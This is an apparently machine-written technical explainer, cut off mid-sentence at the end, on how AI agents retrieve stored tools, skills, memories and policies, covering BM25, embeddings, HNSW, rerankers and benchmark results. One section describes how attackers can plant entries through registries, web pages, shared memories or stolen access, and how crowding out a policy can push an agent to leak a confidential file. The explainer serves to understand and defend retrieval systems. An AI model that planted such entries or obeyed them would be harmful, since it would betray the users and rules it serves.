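# How AI agents retrieve stored memories, policies and tools at scale, and how planted entries mislead them

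## What agents store and how a stored entry reaches a decision

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. At each step, the model reads the state of the task, chooses an action such as running a search or editing a file, and reads the result. Much of what it needs is kept outside the model in a store, a collection of text and code that people, and often the agent itself, keep adding to. Each item in the store is called an entry. Retrieval searches the store and passes a few entries to the model. Because the model sees only those entries from the store, anyone who can influence the search can influence what the agent does without changing the model.

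### The four kinds of entry

A tool is a function or service that the agent can call. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of `get_weather`, which takes a location and a temperature unit and returns the weather there. Like Anthropic's, tool definitions under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, include a unique name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs. The model does not normally see the code behind a tool, so it relies on the definition, which is written by whoever publishes the tool.

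A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with code, for a kind of task. In the format described in Agent Skills' *what are skills*, it is a folder with one required file, which holds a name, a description and the instructions. For example, the PDF Processing skill in Anthropic's *Why use Skills* covers extracting text and tables, filling in forms and merging documents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from tools, which can look similar, by their content. A tool supplies a single operation, while a skill includes guidance on when to use operations, in what order, and what to do when something fails.

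A memory is a record that the agent keeps from earlier interactions and recalls in later ones. For example, after producing a transcript, an agent might note that the user wants speakers' names in the margin. A policy is a written rule that the agent consults, such as a company's requirement that interview recordings stay on company machines. Both consist entirely of text, with no function for the agent to call, and take effect when the model reads them.

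An agent with a dozen short entries can read them all, but the text adds up quickly. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's context window limits how many it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a typical setup that connects GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk through 58 tools. Their definitions use about 55,000 tokens before the agent has done any work. Slack's 11 tools account for about 21,000 of those tokens, or nearly 2,000 each on average. Anthropic's engineers report having seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens.

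Those stores are small. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assembled 43,215 tools whose documentation averages about 175 tokens per tool, or some 7.5 million in total. Skills are longer. In *SkillRet* (2026), a benchmark for skill retrieval, the median skill has 1,583 tokens and the whole collection has about 37.1 million. The largest public registry that Zhou and colleagues list, SkillsMP, holds more than 700,000 skills. Reading all of that before each decision would cost too much, and a crowded context also makes the model worse at picking the right tool. Shi and colleagues point out that training a model to memorise the catalogue is also impractical, because tools change too often to keep retraining it.

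### From storage to action

Suppose a journalist asks an agent to transcribe a confidential interview on her own laptop, with timestamps. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of about 80,000 skills. One of them, speech-to-text, fits the request because it runs a transcription model locally and returns timestamped text. The benchmark also includes audio-transcriber, a cloud service for uploaded audio files, and video-subtitle-sync, which aligns subtitles with a video. For this request both are distractors, harmless entries that resemble the right one but do not do the job.

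Publishers write tools and skills, administrators write policies, and the agent itself writes many of its memories, all long before the request that retrieves them. An indexing program then turns each entry into a form that a search can compare with queries, and the program's designer decides which parts of the entry are searchable. Anthropic's tool search covers the names and descriptions of tools and their inputs. *SkillBrowser* (2026), a system for selecting skills, keeps a skill's full instructions apart from the search data and builds separate searchable views for its description, capabilities, conditions of use and some typical queries. These views omit any section on when the skill should not be used, because a warning against a task could match a request for that task.

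The text used for search can therefore differ from the text the agent later follows. The first-stage model of Zheng and colleagues takes in at most 2,500 characters of a skill's instructions. The median skill in *SkillRet* is more than 6,000 characters long, assuming roughly four characters per token.

When the request arrives, the system queries the index with either the journalist's own words or a search phrase that the agent writes. In Anthropic's design, the model writes the search, the service returns up to five matching tools by default and expands them into full definitions, and the model picks one and calls it. Skills usually reach the model in two stages. Anthropic's system loads the name and description of every installed skill when the agent starts, and the model opens the full file only if it judges the skill relevant. This works for the skills on one person's machine, but for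 a registry the size of SkillsMP, even 30 tokens per skill would add up to 21 million tokens, so the system has to search first.

Zhou and colleagues separate retrieval, which cuts a large pool of skills down to a few candidates, from selection, in which the agent chooses which one to run. The distinction matters because running a skill has effects outside the conversation. For example, if the agent chooses audio-transcriber, the confidential recording leaves the laptop. Memories and policies don't go through a separate selection step. The system puts the retrieved text straight into the context, where it influences the model's decision along with everything else there.

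### Matching a query to an entry

The older way of matching compares words. BM25, a ranking formula that dates from the search engines of the 1990s, adds up a score for every query word that occurs in the entry:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\frac{N}{n_t}\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L_d}{L_{avg}}\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of entries in the store, $n_t$ the number that contain the word $t$, $f_t$ the number of times $t$ occurs in this entry, and $L_d/L_{avg}$ the entry's length relative to the average. The first factor gives rare words more weight. In a store of 80,000 entries, a word found in 80 of them has a weight of 6.9, and a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. The second factor rises each time the word is repeated, but by rapidly shrinking amounts, and it is lower for longer entries. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*, a textbook chapter, recommends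 a $k_1$ between 1.2 and 2. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and an entry of average length, a word that occurs once contributes its weight, and a word that occurs ten times contributes 1.96 times its weight.

BM25 does well with exact names and technical terms and badly with paraphrase. If the journalist asks to have her interview "typed up", neither word matches "speech-to-text". Shi and colleagues found that requests share far fewer words with the right tools' documentation than ordinary search queries share with the passages that answer them.

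An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A trained model produces these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow from a common origin, cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. To compute it, a program multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 for arrows pointing in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles.

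Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a meaning that a person could name. This example uses three invented numbers per embedding to show the arithmetic. The journalist's query is (2, 2, 1), an arrow of length 3.

| Entry | Embedding | Sum of products | Product of lengths | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speech-to-text | (6, 3, 2) | 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 0.95 |
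| audio-transcriber | (3, 4, 0) | 6 + 8 + 0 = 14 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0.93 |
| video-subtitle-sync | (0, 3, 4) | 0 + 6 + 4 = 10 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0.67 |

Retrieval returns the k highest-ranked entries, called the top-k. With k = 2, the agent sees speech-to-text and audio-transcriber, whose scores differ by 0.02. The score measures only how similar the texts are, not whether a skill works, who wrote it, or whether it would send the recording to someone else's server.

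Many systems add a second, slower model, called a reranker, to distinguish between such close candidates. The embedding model processes the query and each entry separately, so the operator can embed the whole store in advance. The reranker reads the query and one entry together and scores the pair, so the score can reflect that the journalist said "on her own laptop" and that audio-transcriber needs an upload. Scoring 80,000 pairs for each request would take far too long. Zheng and colleagues rerank 20 candidates, having also tried 10 and 50. They trained their reranker to compare the candidates with one another because nearly all of them look plausible by that stage.

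A reranker can only reorder the entries that the first stage retrieves. *The Router Within* (2026), a paper on choosing skills, reports first-stage results for four sets of queries. On the hardest set, one embedding model's top 20 included a correct skill for 62 per cent of queries, so no reranker working from those lists could have put a correct skill first more often than that.

### Searching without comparing everything

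Comparing the query with every embedding in the store finds the exact nearest entries, but the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the store. It can still be fast for large stores. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) reports that an exact scan of a million 128-number vectors took 94 milliseconds. Scanning a store of 80,000 skills with 1,024 numbers each takes less arithmetic than that. Approximate search, which examines only part of the store and occasionally misses a nearest entry, becomes worthwhile with many millions of entries or a great many queries per second.

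HNSW, the method Malkov and Yashunin introduced, is a common form of it. It treats every embedding as a point in a graph and links each point to a limited number of near neighbours, M. The graph has layers: the ground layer holds all the points, and each layer above holds a random sample of the one below. At the setting Malkov and Yashunin suggest, a point has a one-in-M chance of also appearing in the next layer up. With 80,000 entries and M = 16, the first layer above the ground has about 5,000 points, the next 300, the next 20 and the top perhaps one. Links are longer where points are sparse, so the upper layers allow big jumps across the store.

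A search begins at a fixed point in the top layer of the graph. It measures the distance from the query to each neighbour of the current point, moves to the neighbour closest to the query, and repeats until no neighbour is closer than the current point. Then it drops a layer and continues from the same point. This is called greedy descent because each move takes the best immediate step without looking further ahead. The search can get stuck at a point whose neighbours are all further from the query, even though a closer entry exists elsewhere in the graph.

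On the ground layer, the search therefore keeps a list of the closest entries found so far instead of a single point. The maximum length of that list, called ef, is the search budget. At each step, the search examines the neighbors of the closest candidate it has not yet explored. It stops when the list is full and that candidate is farther from the query than the farthest entry on the list. It then returns the k entries closest to the query. A larger ef means more comparisons and fewer misses.

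Malkov and Yashunin argue that search work grows only with the logarithm of the store's size, because the number of layers grows that slowly and the expected number of steps within a layer stays constant. The argument assumes an ideal graph. Their simulations support this growth rate for vectors of a few numbers, but they concede that longer vectors need further evidence, and text embeddings are long. On real data with roughly 100 to 270 numbers per vector, HNSW was clearly faster than the rival methods they tested.

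To add an entry, the program uses the same procedure to find the entry's neighbours, then links it to them in both directions. It doesn't need to rebuild the graph, so a new entry can appear in results as soon as it is linked, whoever wrote it.

### How researchers score retrieval

Three measures are common in the literature. Hit@1 is the share of queries for which a correct entry ranks first. Recall@k is the share of a query's correct entries that appear in the top k, averaged over all queries. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG@k, adds up a credit for each correct entry in the top k, usually 1/log₂(rank + 1), so that lower-ranked entries count for less, and divides the sum by the sum for a perfect ordering. If a query has only one correct entry, the score is 1 when that entry ranks first and 0.5 when it ranks third.

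Definitions of retrieval measures vary slightly between papers. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, 51 of the 75 main queries need more than one skill, but Hit@1 counts a success when any one of them ranks first. *The Router Within* reports recall as the share of queries with at least one right skill in the top 20, which is easier to achieve than finding them all. Shi and colleagues also report a stricter measure, completeness, which is 1 only if every tool the task needs is in the top k. In approximate search, recall instead means the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search found. An index can have perfect recall in this sense and still return nothing useful if the nearest embeddings belong to the wrong entries.

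### What an attacker can do, and to what end

To exploit this path, an attacker has to get text into the store. The result is a planted entry, and there are broadly four ways to create one. The first is to publish a tool or skill in an open registry. The attacker then writes the name, description and contents, and can often read the competing entries. The second is to put text on a web page or in an email that the agent will read, and count on the agent to save some of it as a memory. This requires no account, but the attacker has less control because the agent chooses the final wording. The third is to talk to the agent as an ordinary user, since conversations can also leave memories. This endangers other people when several users share one memory store. The fourth is to gain direct write access through a stolen password, an insider or a careless configuration, which lets the attacker write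 any kind of entry, including policies.

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access. They may know which embedding model the system uses, what else is in the store and what users tend to ask, or they may have to guess. An experiment that grants full knowledge and direct write access shows what is possible in principle, but it may be weak evidence of what a stranger with a registry account could do.

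One goal attackers have is to get a planted entry into the search results at any rank. Researchers measure this by the retrieval success rate, the share of queries whose top-k results contain at least one planted entry. In the worked example, a planted entry with the embedding (2, 2, 1) would score 1.00, the maximum, and come first.

The attacker also wants the agent to choose the planted entry and act on it. A planted skill can rank first in the search results and still go unused, because the model reads the descriptions and chooses another skill, such as speech-to-text. The choice is less distinct for memories and policies, since the model reads everything it receives. The attack then depends on whether the planted text influences the model's decision. The attack success rate measures this stage as the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Each study defines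 the rate differently, and some count only trials in which retrieval had already succeeded.

The attacker's remaining goal is to hide the right entry. With k = 2, one planted entry ranked above speech-to-text still leaves the journalist's skill in the results, and a second one removes it. Hiding a tool or skill mostly helps the attacker's own entry by removing competition, but hiding a policy can be the whole attack. If the rule that recordings must stay on company machines drops out of the results, the agent has no sign that the rule exists and may upload the file through a legitimate cloud service. The entries that pushed the rule out don't need to contain any instructions.

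## How the right tool or skill is found

An agent can end up with the wrong tool if the index omits the text that distinguishes one entry from similar ones, the first search misses the right entry, the reranker puts another entry above it, or the agent sees the right entry but chooses another. Researchers have measured each of these failures, described below, in stores that no attacker had touched.

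### What the index contains

An agent usually sees only a skill's name and description at first, so a search could use only those two fields and leave out the instructions, or body. Zheng and colleagues measured how much accuracy a search would lose this way, using 75 requests from their skill benchmark for which experts had identified the correct skills. They ran three systems with names and descriptions only, then again with the beginning of each body included. Model sizes are in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training.

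| System | Hit@1, names and descriptions | Hit@1, body included |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, 0.6 billion parameters | 18.7% | 56.0% |
| Embedding model, 8 billion parameters | 25.3% | 64.0% |
| The 8-billion model plus an 8-billion reranker | 24.0% | 68.0% |

Hiding the body cut Hit@1 by 37 to 44 points. The short length of descriptions doesn't seem to explain this loss, even though the median description in this store has 21 words and the median body has 704. If it did, the loss should be smaller for skills with longer descriptions, but it did not shrink consistently. With the larger embedding model, the loss was 27 points for correct skills with descriptions of up to 19 words and 32 points for those with more than 35.

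Another explanation is that people write poor descriptions. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini read the body of each correct skill and write a new description of 40 to 60 words, without seeing the request. Hit@1 for three retrieve-and-rerank systems rose from 24–27 per cent to 53–61 per cent, so much of the missing information fits into about 50 words. Searching the body still scored 7 to 21 points higher. The test also favours the new descriptions, because only the correct skills received them while tens of thousands of competing skills kept their old ones.

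The models might also have lacked practice with short entries. To check this, the team trained the same small embedding model on the same 37,979 examples twice, once with bodies and once without. The version trained with bodies scored 65.3 per cent and the version trained without them scored 51.3 per cent. When the team gave the latter the rewritten descriptions, its score fell to 32.0 per cent. A description that tells a human reader more can evidently be worse for a particular search model.

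These controls are strong evidence that bodies hold information the descriptions lack, but the size of the effect is less certain. The main set has 75 requests, so each one moves the score by 1.3 points. On a second set of 256 requests written by a language model, including the body improved the three retrieve-and-rerank systems by 17 to 21 points, about half the effect on the main set. That is still a larger gain than most changes of search model produce, and the operator can get it without showing the agent more text.

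### The first search

On the skill benchmark, embeddings beat keywords easily. BM25 put a correct skill first for 31.4 per cent of requests, even with skill bodies in the index, while the untrained embedding models did so for between 43 and 64 per cent. The advantage is much smaller on tools. In March 2025, Shi and colleagues published results from ToolRet, a benchmark of 7,615 requests over the tools they had collected. They scored each model by nDCG@10, scaled so that 100 is a perfect ordering. BM25 scored 22.32. ColBERT, a neural model that does well on ordinary document search, scored 19.46, and the best embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, scored 33.83.

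The right tool is hard to find partly because requests share few words with the correct tools. On ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, ToolRet's requests and their correct tools average 0.06, compared with 0.34 for MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches. Low overlap can't fully explain the difficulty, since HotpotQA, a question-answering set routinely used to test search models, has an overlap of only 0.11.

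Shi and colleagues also point to the models' training. Most of the models trained on pairs of questions and passages about the same subject, but the right tool is often not about the subject of the request. For example, someone who wants to know what a lecturer said in a video needs a transcription tool, whose documentation may not mention lectures. General search ability still carries over to some extent. Across models, scores on ToolRet and on a standard retrieval benchmark had a correlation of 0.79, though the ToolRet scores were lower.

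Telling the search what kind of tool to look for helps a lot. When Shi and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to each request, NV-Embed-v1's score rose to 42.71, and a reranker scored highest, at 47.52. However, GPT-4o had written those instructions to match the correct tools, which a real agent doesn't know in advance. BM25's score also rose, from 22.32 to 36.46, even though BM25 can't follow instructions, so some of the gain must come from useful words in the instructions.

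The scoring may also be too harsh. ToolRet merges more than 30 datasets and counts a tool as correct only if the request's original dataset listed it, so an equally good tool from another dataset counts as a miss. Shi and colleagues defend this by arguing that similar tools usually differ in some detail that matters. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2026 re-annotation of ToolRet that added equivalent tools to the answer key and found that the original labels understated retrievers' performance. Zhang's own ToolRet scores are much higher than the originals, but they come from an easier test in which the retriever searches only the tools from each request's own dataset. The 33.83 is best read as a baseline for general-purpose models in early 2025, given only the request.

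Training on the task closes part of the gap. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a realistic request for each of 37,979 skills without naming the skill. They then trained the 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model to place each request closer to its skill than to ten wrong ones. Four of the wrong skills came from the nearest embeddings, three shared words with the right skill, two came from its category and one was random. The trained model reached 65.3 per cent Hit@1, slightly above the untrained model thirteen times its size.

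Near-duplicates complicate this kind of training. In an open registry, several authors publish much the same skill under different names, so some of the skills labelled wrong would do the job. Training the model to push them away teaches it a false distinction. Zheng and colleagues therefore dropped any wrong skill that shared the right one's name, had largely the same body text, or had an embedding with a cosine similarity above 0.92 to the right one's. This removed 39,065 pairs, about a tenth of the total, and raised Hit@1 by four points. The name and text checks caught all but 326 of those pairs. The filter applies only to training, so near-duplicates remain in the searchable store, where the benchmark still counts retrieving one as an error.

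A hybrid search runs a keyword search and an embedding search and merges the two ranked lists. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives an entry a score of 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears in and adds the scores. An entry that ranks tenth in both lists gets 1/70 + 1/70 = 0.029. An entry that ranks first by embedding but shares no word with the request gets 1/61 = 0.016, so it ranks lower. Hybrid search therefore favours entries that rank well in both lists. It helps when a request contains an exact product name or error code, but it can hurt when the user has paraphrased.

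### Reranking the shortlist

Zheng and colleagues pass the top 20 skills from their trained embedding model to a small reranker, which they also trained. Together the two models, with 1.2 billion parameters in total, reached 74.0 per cent Hit@1, compared with 65.3 per cent for the embedding model alone and 68.0 per cent for an untrained pair with 16 billion parameters. Extending the shortlist to 50 lowered accuracy by about two points, because each extra candidate gives the reranker another chance to choose wrongly.

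The reranker depends heavily on how it learns. The usual approach, pointwise training, presents one skill at a time and asks for a yes or no. Listwise training presents all 20 candidates and minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(q,s^+)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{20}e^{f(q,s_i)}}$$

where $f(q,s)$ is the score for request $q$ and skill $s$, and $s^+$ is the correct skill. Only differences between scores matter here, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the fraction unchanged. The model can improve only by moving the right skill away from its competitors. With listwise training the pipeline reached 74.0 per cent. With pointwise training it reached 43.3 per cent, far worse than having no reranker. In one case, a request for documentation of a web service, the embedding model had ranked the right skill first. The pointwise reranker gave every related candidate a score of about 0.52 and dropped the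 right one to 18th place.

Speech-to-text, the skill that suited the journalist, shows how the two stages interact. One benchmark request is to index a video tutorial by extracting and timestamping what the speaker says, and speech-to-text is the correct skill. The small untrained embedding model ranks it 25th, so with a cut-off at 20 the reranker never receives it. The 8-billion-parameter embedding model ranks it sixth, so its reranker does receive it. But this untrained 16-billion-parameter pair still puts video-explorer first, a skill that matches the word "video" but doesn't transcribe anything. The trained embedding model ranks speech-to-text first, and the trained reranker keeps it there.

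The difference also affected whether agents completed the task. Zheng and colleagues gave the top-ranked skill to four agents, three times each. The agents failed all 12 attempts with video-explorer and completed nine with speech-to-text.

A reranker can recover an entry ranked well down the list. For a request to reproduce a research paper's code, the trained embedding model ranked the right skill 13th and the reranker moved it to first. Zheng and colleagues ran each of the 75 requests against two versions of the store, one with extra distractors. Over those 150 runs, the reranker corrected 19 first-place errors and introduced 6. In another 33 runs, neither stage put a correct skill first. Some of those requests require the agent to infer a step, which similarity scores can't do. To find fraud in a set of invoice images, the agent first needs a skill for extracting tables from documents,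 but the request mentions fraud, and the search returned fraud-detection tools.

Averaged over all tasks, the trained pipeline has a modest practical advantage over the untrained 16-billion-parameter pair. The four agents completed 27.6 per cent of the benchmark's tasks with the pipeline's first choice of skill and 25.8 per cent with the pair's. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether this 1.8-point difference could be due to chance. The agents completed 14.9 per cent of tasks with no skill and 32.7 per cent with the correct skills supplied.

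### Requests that need several tools

A pipeline can also score higher on Hit@1 yet be worse at finding every skill a request needs. One request in the benchmark, to design a controller for a heating system, needs five skills. The untrained 16-billion pair found all five in its top ten, while the trained pipeline found one. Across the requests that need several skills, the trained pipeline ranked a correct skill first more often, but it recovered the whole set for 35.3 per cent of requests, against 38.2 per cent for the untrained pair. Each of its training examples named only one correct skill, so training did little to teach it which skills are needed together.

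Retrieval for a task with several dependent steps is best measured by completeness, which gives credit only when the search returns every needed tool. High completeness is much harder to reach than high recall. If a search finds each tool with probability 0.9 and the finds are independent, it returns the full set for only 53 per cent of requests that need six tools (0.9⁶). In Zhang's analysis of ToolRet, five retrievers had the needed tool in their top ten for 58 to 67 per cent of single-tool requests, but had the full set for only 8 to 17 per cent of requests that needed four or more tools. The best retriever for single-tool requests was not the best for the others, so an average over a benchmark made up mostly of single-tool requests can lead a developer to choose the wrong one.

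Zhang then compared several ways of finding complete sets of tools on two collections. AppWorld simulates everyday apps with 456 callable functions, and the median request needs six. MCP-Bench has 257 tools from real servers. The table shows the share of requests for which all the needed tools were in the top 16, and the number of language-model calls each method makes per request.

| Method | Model calls | AppWorld | MCP-Bench |
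|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 0 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Embeddings (e5-base) | 0 | 6.4% | 33.0% |
| Graph of dependencies between tools | 0 | 9.6% | 24.3% |
| Choose a server, then a tool | 1 | 0% | 24.3% |
| Split the request, search for each part | 1 | 3.5% | 35.9% |
| Model browses a hierarchy of tools | 31–38 | 30.1% | 39.8% |
| Retriever trained on sets of tools (COLT) | 0 | 32.8% | 58.3% |

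Only two methods, COLT and the browsing method, found every tool needed for more than a tenth of the AppWorld requests. COLT needs example requests with known tool sets from the same collection, 75 to 90 of them in these tests. The browsing method needs no examples but takes about five minutes per request. Splitting the request more than doubled recall on AppWorld compared with the embedding model it relies on, from 19 to 42 per cent, but it still hardly ever found every tool a request needed.

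The two leading methods also fail differently. More than half of the tools COLT missed on AppWorld ranked between 17th and 50th, where a longer list or a reranker could recover them. The browsing method usually found the function named in the request and then stopped, without looking for the functions that supply its inputs, such as a login. All these results come from fairly small embedding models and one language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so stronger models might change the figures.

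Zhang tested whether completeness matters in practice by running an agent on 60 AppWorld tasks with COLT's top 16 functions. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks with a complete set of functions and on 2 of the 39 with an incomplete one. Those 39 tasks might just have been harder, so Zhang also ran them with the correct functions. The agent then succeeded on 26, which suggests that most of the failures came from retrieval.

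### Searching again during the task

An agent that searches only once, at the start, has to anticipate everything the task will need. An agent can instead search whenever it finds that something is missing. Anthropic's tool search allows this, since the model writes its own queries and can search again later. In internal tests on tasks with large tool libraries, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49 to 74 per cent and of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent. Anthropic also reported an 85 per cent reduction in token use. Newer models have since replaced both models. The tests compared tool search with loading every tool definition at the start, so they don't show whether repeated search works better than one good search.

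*Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2026) made that comparison with 1,897 tools and three models: GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Its harder test, PlanBench-XL, consists of retail tasks that need at least five tool calls in sequence. In one, the user gives a shipment number and asks when a refund was completed. The agent has to get from the shipment to the order, then to the return request, the internal review, the refund transaction and finally the completion time. The later tools have little in common with the wording of the request, so a search on that wording tends to miss them. After each step, though, the agent can describe exactly what it needs next, such as a tool that turns a review number into a refund number.

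GPT-6 Luna, Gemini and GLM each failed all 75 sampled tasks when given the 50 best matches from one initial search. With 500 matches, more than a quarter of the catalogue, they completed between 19 and 31 per cent. MCP-Zero, a method that lets the agent request tools as it works, raised Gemini's result from 31 to 37 per cent and GLM's from 23 to 32 per cent, but did not improve GPT-6 Luna's. Two other methods that search repeatedly often used up their search allowance and completed no more than 12 per cent. Even the best of these results were far below the 76 to 100 per cent that the models achieved when the researchers gave them only the right tools.

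An agent sometimes can't tell from descriptions which of several plausible tools will work. Mazhar and colleagues propose a method called BRIA, which tries them out. When an agent has two or more candidates for the same need, the system makes a copy of the task for each one, and each copy investigates its candidate by running tools. The agent then compares the outcomes and keeps only the useful ones, so failed attempts don't fill its context. In one task, the agent had to find details of a purchase without being told which of two databases held them. One copy searched a film database and found nothing, and the other found the record in a shop database. MCP-Zero tried the options in order and stopped at the first plausible record, which lacked the answer.

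BRIA equalled or beat MCP-Zero with every model, and on PlanBench-XL it used less than half as many input tokens. The differences in tasks solved there were small. BRIA solved 17 tasks to MCP-Zero's 14 with GPT-6 Luna and 29 to 24 with GLM, and both solved 28 with Gemini. On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks on real servers, BRIA led MCP-Zero by 2 to 14 points. When the agent repeats a query, BRIA returns the next tools down the list instead of the same ones. Without this feature, GPT-6 Luna's success rate on PlanBench-XL fell from 22.7 to 16.0 per cent.

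Running a tool to see whether it fits can itself do harm. Mazhar and colleagues restrict the copies to tools that don't change anything, and they postpone work on tools that place orders or edit records. That restriction wouldn't have protected the journalist, because a trial of audio-transcriber changes no records but sends her confidential recording to the cloud before the agent has decided whether to use the service.

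### Generating a tool's identifier

Some researchers train the language model to write the identifier of the tool to use, without a separate search. ToolGen, an early system of this kind, adds one new token to the model's vocabulary for every tool. Fang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToolWeaver* that covering the 46,985 tools in the ToolBench benchmark this way would add as many tokens to a vocabulary that starts with about 128,000. The new tokens also start with no connection to each other, so the model has to learn from scratch that a weather tool and an air-quality tool are related.

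ToolWeaver gives each tool a short sequence of codes instead. It starts with an embedding of the tool's documentation and finds the closest match in a codebook, a list of K reference vectors. It records the matching vector's number, subtracts that vector from the embedding, and repeats this on the remainder with the next codebook. With L codebooks, it can distinguish up to K<sup>L</sup> tools while adding only K × L tokens. Two codebooks of 256 vectors, for example, would cover 65,536 tools with 512 new tokens. Training also makes the codes more similar for tools that past tasks have used together, so the weather and air-quality tools can share their first code. When the model writes an identifier, the system blocks any sequence that doesn't belong to an existing tool.

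ToolWeaver scored 88.0 for nDCG@1 and ToolGen scored 81.0 on ToolBench's hardest requests, which combine tools from different categories. A conventional retriever trained on the same benchmark scored 28.0 in a rerun by Fang and colleagues and 52.0 in earlier published results. ToolWeaver's pass rate on those requests was 52.2 per cent and ToolGen's was 36.3 per cent, though ToolGen was slightly ahead on requests that stay within one category. These scores are not comparable with those on ToolRet, where most of the models had never trained on the benchmark's requests.

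The new vocabulary also makes the model worse at ordinary language. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.3 for the original Llama-3-8B to 25.4 with ToolWeaver and 104.5 with ToolGen. Summary quality fell less, and ToolWeaver's summaries were close to the original model's. The method also requires fine-tuning the agent's own model, whereas a search index works with any model and can add new entries immediately.

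### Names first or full text

After retrieval, the system has to decide how much of each entry to show the agent. Su, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, compared three ways of doing this on 5,400 problems in mathematics, logic, medicine, programming and tool use. They mixed the 636 skills needed for the problems with 25,626 others from the web and searched the whole collection with BM25. The first method puts the full text of the top-ranked skill into the context. The second shows the model the names and descriptions of the top 50 skills and requires it to pick one, which it then receives in full. The third, progressive disclosure, shows the same list but lets the model decide whether to open any.

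| Model | No skill | Top skill in full | Must pick from 50 | May open any of 50 | Correct skill given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.8% | 32.7% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 52.7% | 59.2% | 48.5% | 64.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 43.4% | 48.5% | 56.6% | 46.7% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 38.8% | 45.5% | 53.3% | 43.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.8% | 54.3% | 62.4% | 55.3% | 67.2% |
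| Qwen3 235B | 53.3% | 56.2% | 62.8% | 59.9% | 67.5% |

All six models did best when they had to pick a skill. Progressive disclosure did better than supplying the top skill's full text for three models and worse for the other three. That comparison is uneven because the full-text arrangement depends entirely on BM25's top result, while the others can draw on 50 candidates. Progressive disclosure and forced selection start from the same list and differ mainly in whether the model has to choose. Leaving the choice open lowered scores by 0.7 to 10.7 points.

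In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues tested how distractors alone affect accuracy. They always included the correct skill among the candidates and added two, four or eight similar but wrong ones. When the model received all of them in full, accuracy dropped sharply as the number of distractors grew. Accuracy dropped less when the model received the names first, and with more distractors it was often higher than with full text. Larger models were not consistently better at ignoring the distractors.

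This is consistent with the finding that hiding a skill's body ruins the search. The search program benefits from reading every body because it scores each one separately, while an agent that reads several together may mix up their instructions. But showing names first means the agent must choose using short descriptions, which also weaken the search. When Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to choose from candidates that the small untrained embedding model had found, it picked a correct skill for 33.3 per cent of requests when it saw only names and descriptions, and for 56.0 per cent when it also saw the bodies.

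Su and colleagues also examined when models open a skill, adding two more recent models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1. The models opened skills at nearly the same rate whether or not the correct one was on the list. They were no more likely to open a skill for problems they could not solve alone than for problems they could.

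## How memories and policies are retrieved

Unlike tool descriptions, which publishers write to be found, many memories are notes an agent makes during other work, without knowing what a user will later ask. Memories also go out of date. Suppose a user mentions a flight to Lisbon on 14 March, moves it to 7 March, and then says the original flight is going ahead after all. All three remarks match a question about the Lisbon date, and their similarity to the question doesn't show which one still holds. If several people share the store, the best match may be about someone else's trip.

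### Writing a memory

*Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten memory systems and describes the steps most of them share. The system cuts the interaction history into units, such as single turns, fixed-size chunks or whole sessions, then turns each unit into one or more records and saves them. When a query arrives, the system retrieves some records and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers. Some systems also merge duplicates and resolve contradictions, but none of the ten prunes its store by default.

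The systems differ most in how they turn conversation into records. The simplest keep the original wording and index it with BM25 or embeddings. This takes little compute and loses nothing, but it leaves all three Lisbon remarks in the store with equal standing. Mem0, a widely used system, has a language model rewrite the conversation as short facts. Mem0 then searches the store for similar facts, and the model decides whether to add the new fact, update an old one or delete it. If this works, the store ends up with one date, 14 March, but the agent may then be unable to say how the plans changed.

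Other systems give the model more control. A-Mem links each new note to related notes and may rewrite the related notes. Letta gives the model tools for reading and writing memory, so the model decides what to save and when to retrieve it.

A search can't recover a detail that extraction left out. Mem0's standard instructions are for extracting personal facts, so Omri and colleagues had to change them for classification tasks, where the agent needed to remember numeric labels. Extraction can also fail completely. MIRIX, which sorts memories into several types, requires the model to produce strictly formatted tool calls. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it built a store with no usable evidence.

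### Scoring memories and following links

Engram, an open-source memory system that Deng (2026), in *Entity-Collision*, used for retrieval experiments, combines keyword and embedding scores:

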